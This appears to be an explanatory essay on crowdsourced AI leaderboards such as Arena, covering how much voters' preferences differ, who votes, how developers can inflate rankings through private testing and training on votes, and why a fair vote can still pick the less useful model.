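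These results suggest that models' strengths differ enough between kinds of request to leave some groups poorly served. But in the simulation, each person makes only one kind of request. Many people ask for code one day and a recipe the next, so the problem may be smaller among real users.

The researchers' alternative builds a ranking in rounds, each time looking for models that suit the people not yet satisfied, much as Fish and colleagues built their slates of statements. The researchers prove that the share of people who prefer an outside model to the chosen set is at most a constant divided by k. The constant is slightly above 16 for a single set of models and about 64 for a full ranking.

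This guarantee is weak for a leaderboard's top places. With k equal to 10, its upper limit on the share of dissatisfied people is 640 per cent, which rules nothing out. But in the simulation, the new rankings passed the full test for every k. The method also has to choose which models each person compares, so Arena could not simply apply it to the votes it already has. The number of comparisons per person grows roughly in proportion to k.

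### How much do real voters differ?

*Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) used an older release of Arena votes, with 13,383 users and 20 models. It calculated a separate ranking for each of the 115 users who had voted at least 25 times, then measured the rank correlation between each user's ranking and the overall one.

They did this with Bradley–Terry scores and again with Elo ratings, a chess system that adjusts two models' scores a little after each vote.

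| | Bradley–Terry | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Average correlation with the overall ranking | 0.043 | 0.432 |
| Lowest and highest user | −0.547 and 0.747 | −0.317 and 0.903 |
| Users with a correlation below 0.5 | 108 of 115 | 80 of 115 |

With Bradley–Terry, 57 per cent of users had a correlation below 0.1. The researchers conclude that a single leaderboard is "actively misleading" for choosing a model.

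The evidence does not support such a strong conclusion. Both columns use the same votes, so the large difference between them comes from the method of calculation. The average user made 59 requests. If each led to one vote between two of the 20 models, each model took part in only about six comparisons per user on average. A model that wins all its comparisons gets an infinitely high score under the basic Bradley–Terry method, so luck can decide much of a personal ranking. Even a user with average tastes would often appear to disagree with the overall ranking.

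Gârbacea and colleagues suspect instead that Elo understates the differences, because it smooths each user's ranking towards the overall one. But a personal Elo rating uses only that person's votes, and it pulls models towards their equal starting scores, not towards the overall order. A useful check would be to repeatedly draw 59 votes at random from all users and measure how far the resulting rankings depart from the overall one. Users' own rankings would be evidence of personal taste only if they departed further than these random ones.

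Some of the differences seem to be real. The researchers predicted each user's scores for the models from the topics and writing style of that user's requests. Their error was 35 per cent smaller for Elo scores, and 12 per cent smaller for Bradley–Terry scores, than if they had used the average user's scores as the prediction. But they tested this method on only 18 users and chose the design of their prediction models using the same 18, so the true improvement is probably smaller.

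### Who votes, and about what?

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes Arena's data as coming from a narrow community whose requests are mostly practical tasks such as coding. The data also lack the demographic details that pollsters use to weight their samples.

PRISM includes those details. In late 2023, the researchers recruited 1,500 English-speaking participants, born in 75 countries, who had 8,011 conversations with 21 models. Participants first completed a survey about themselves and their values. In each conversation, they wrote an opening message, read replies from up to four models and rated each on a slider from "terrible" to "perfect". They then continued the conversation with the model they rated highest. The researchers asked participants to hold some conversations about their values, some about controversial subjects and some about anything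 they liked.

PRISM's ranking depended on who took part and what they talked about. PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants in the United States than overall, a small Llama model ranked seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher in Africa. Zephyr 7B did well in conversations about controversial subjects but not in open-ended ones, and Claude 2 did the opposite. When the researchers applied the same method to Arena's votes, GPT models did significantly better than in PRISM, and some open models did worse.

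These comparisons can't separate the effect of who took part from the effect of the conditions. PRISM's participants were paid, talked about more contentious subjects and saw replies limited to about 50 words. Different groups also asked about different things. But people disagreed even about replies to nearly identical questions. For example, seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked some version of "Does God exist?", and their preferences differed.

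The researchers then tested what happens when one group chooses a model for others. They drew many samples from the US and UK participants, found the model each sample rated highest on average, and checked how well that model suited the wider population. Smaller samples were more likely to pick a worse model. Samples drawn from only one group tended to choose models that suited people outside it less well. In one US comparison, the choices of 100 white participants seemed to suit the whole population better than those of 100 representative participants, but suited non-white participants less well.

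No model was most people's favourite. The most popular model in PRISM's US sample was the participant's first choice in 45 per cent of the conversations where it appeared, usually against three others. That is well above the 25 per cent expected by chance, but participants preferred another reply more than half the time. Some of them may have been reacting to one weak reply rather than showing a lasting preference for another model. PRISM's rankings are out of date because its models are old, but there is no obvious reason why newer models would make people's tastes more alike.

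### How far can developers influence the result?

A high rank on Arena is valuable publicity, so developers have a reason to aim for it. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 2 million comparisons involving 243 models and found that some companies privately tested many versions of a model before choosing which one to publish. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

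Picking the best of many scores inflates the result, because the top score probably reflects luck as well as quality. Arena replied that its rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could use them. It estimated the inflation at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said the effect disappears as new votes arrive. It also promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes.

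Even 11 points would lift the tenth model on the November 2026 leaderboard to fourth place. New votes correct for luck in the developer's choice of version, but a version that wins because Arena's voters like its style will keep winning with those voters, whatever other people think of it.

With Llama 4, for example, Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had entered a version customized "to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena added the publicly available version separately and said it would change its rules. Its policy, updated in April (Arena, 2026), requires developers to confirm in writing that the model they test is identical to the one they will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can re-evaluate it.

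Developers can also learn from the votes. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2 per cent of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4 per cent, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7 per cent. To test how useful the data might be, they raised its share of a model's training mix from zero to 70 per cent, and the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. Arena objected that ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and uses a language model as the judge. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to handle the kinds of requests Arena's users make, but not how many human votes it would gain.

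Both sides have interests in this dispute. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which enters its own models in Arena's rankings. Arena sells detailed evaluations to developers and other companies, and Constantin reports that this business had reached $100 million in annualized revenue by June 2026. These interests don't show that anyone's figures are wrong, but they are reasons to want the underlying data published.

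Changing a few well-chosen votes can reorder models with close scores. With 10,000 votes between the seventh and tenth models, the scores predict a split of about 5,029 to 4,971, and switching 30 votes would reverse it. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) reports that removing very few votes can change which models are at the top. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) found that, in seven sets of comparisons, dropping, adding or flipping fewer than 1 per cent of them substantially affected the ranking. These studies looked for the most influential votes, so random errors would affect the rankings much less. Arena reduces the problem by showing margins of error and treating models within them as tied.

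### A fair vote can still favour the worse model

Even if a representative sample of people voted and no developer interfered, the ranking could put the less useful model first, because a vote does not show how much the choice matters to the voter.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out how bad this can get. They assume that each person gets a benefit u, between 0 and 1, from each model, and votes for A over B with probability

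1 / [1 + e^(−β(u_A − u_B))].

The number β determines how reliably people vote for the model that benefits them more. The distortion of a voting method is the worst-case ratio of the highest average benefit any model could provide to the average benefit of the model the method picks. A distortion of 1 would mean the method always picks the best model.

Suppose β = 5 and there are 100 people. For 19 of them, model A helps a lot (a benefit of 1) and model B is useless (0). For the other 81, A is useless and B helps slightly (0.1).

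| | 19 people | 81 people | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit from A | 1 | 0 | 0.19 on average |
| Benefit from B | 0 | 0.1 | 0.081 on average |
| Chance of voting for A | 99.3% | 37.8% | 49.5% of votes |

B wins narrowly, although A provides more than twice the average benefit. The 19 people who prefer A care ten times as much about the choice as the other 81, but their votes are only about four times as far from an even split. A person who is almost certain to vote for A can't express a stronger preference by voting.

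A better way of counting the votes would not solve this problem. With 20 people in the first group and 80 in the second, the vote is almost exactly tied. If A and B swapped roles, the totals would look the same, so nobody could tell from one vote per person which model provides more benefit. Gölz and colleagues prove that when there are many models and each person votes once, every counting method has a distortion of at least

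(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

which is about 2.5 when β is 5. For the Bradley–Terry ranking, the worst case is higher than this but no higher than its square, about 6.4, provided the site draws the two models in each comparison independently. If it doesn't, there may be no upper limit. The researchers find this concerning because Arena shows new and highly ranked models more often. Arena's explanation is that showing the best models more often gives users a better experience.

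These are worst cases, and they don't show that Arena's current leader is a poor choice, because nobody has measured how much Arena's users benefit from each model. The calculation also assumes that one person's benefit can be compared with another's, which is hard to justify in practice. PRISM's sliders record how strong a preference is, which votes don't, but Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that one person's 80 may not mean the same as another's.

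### The case for votes

Despite these problems, votes can measure things that an answer key can't. Arena's users bring their own requests, including letters, travel plans and difficult personal questions, and new requests arrive every day. Singh and colleagues, who are among Arena's sharpest critics, agree that multiple-choice exams have failed to reflect such open-ended uses. Voting also doesn't require anyone to decide in advance what makes a reply good. Arena scores even correlated somewhat with how well models predicted people's answers on SimBench, though this result came from only eight models.

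LMArena defends training on its data with a similar argument, that it is good if models "optimize for millions of people's preferences". This is persuasive for users who resemble the voters and ask for similar things, but less so for people who rarely vote. Improving a model for the average voter can also make it worse for a minority.

Researchers can also reanalyze the votes to answer narrower questions. LMArena has developed statistical methods that separate the effects of a reply's style and sentiment from the effects of its other qualities. Haghtalab and colleagues mention another method, Prompt-to-Leaderboard, which produces different rankings for different requests.

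Reweighting votes can change which model ranks first. Suppose 80 of 100 votes are about coding, where model A beats model B 60 per cent of the time, and 20 are about personal advice, where A wins only 30 per cent. A wins 54 per cent of all votes. For a population that asks for coding help and personal advice equally often, A's share would be 45 per cent, so B should rank first. Arena can make this kind of correction because it records users' requests. Correcting for age, country or political views would require asking voters about themselves, as PRISM did, and collecting enough votes from each group to estimate its preferences.
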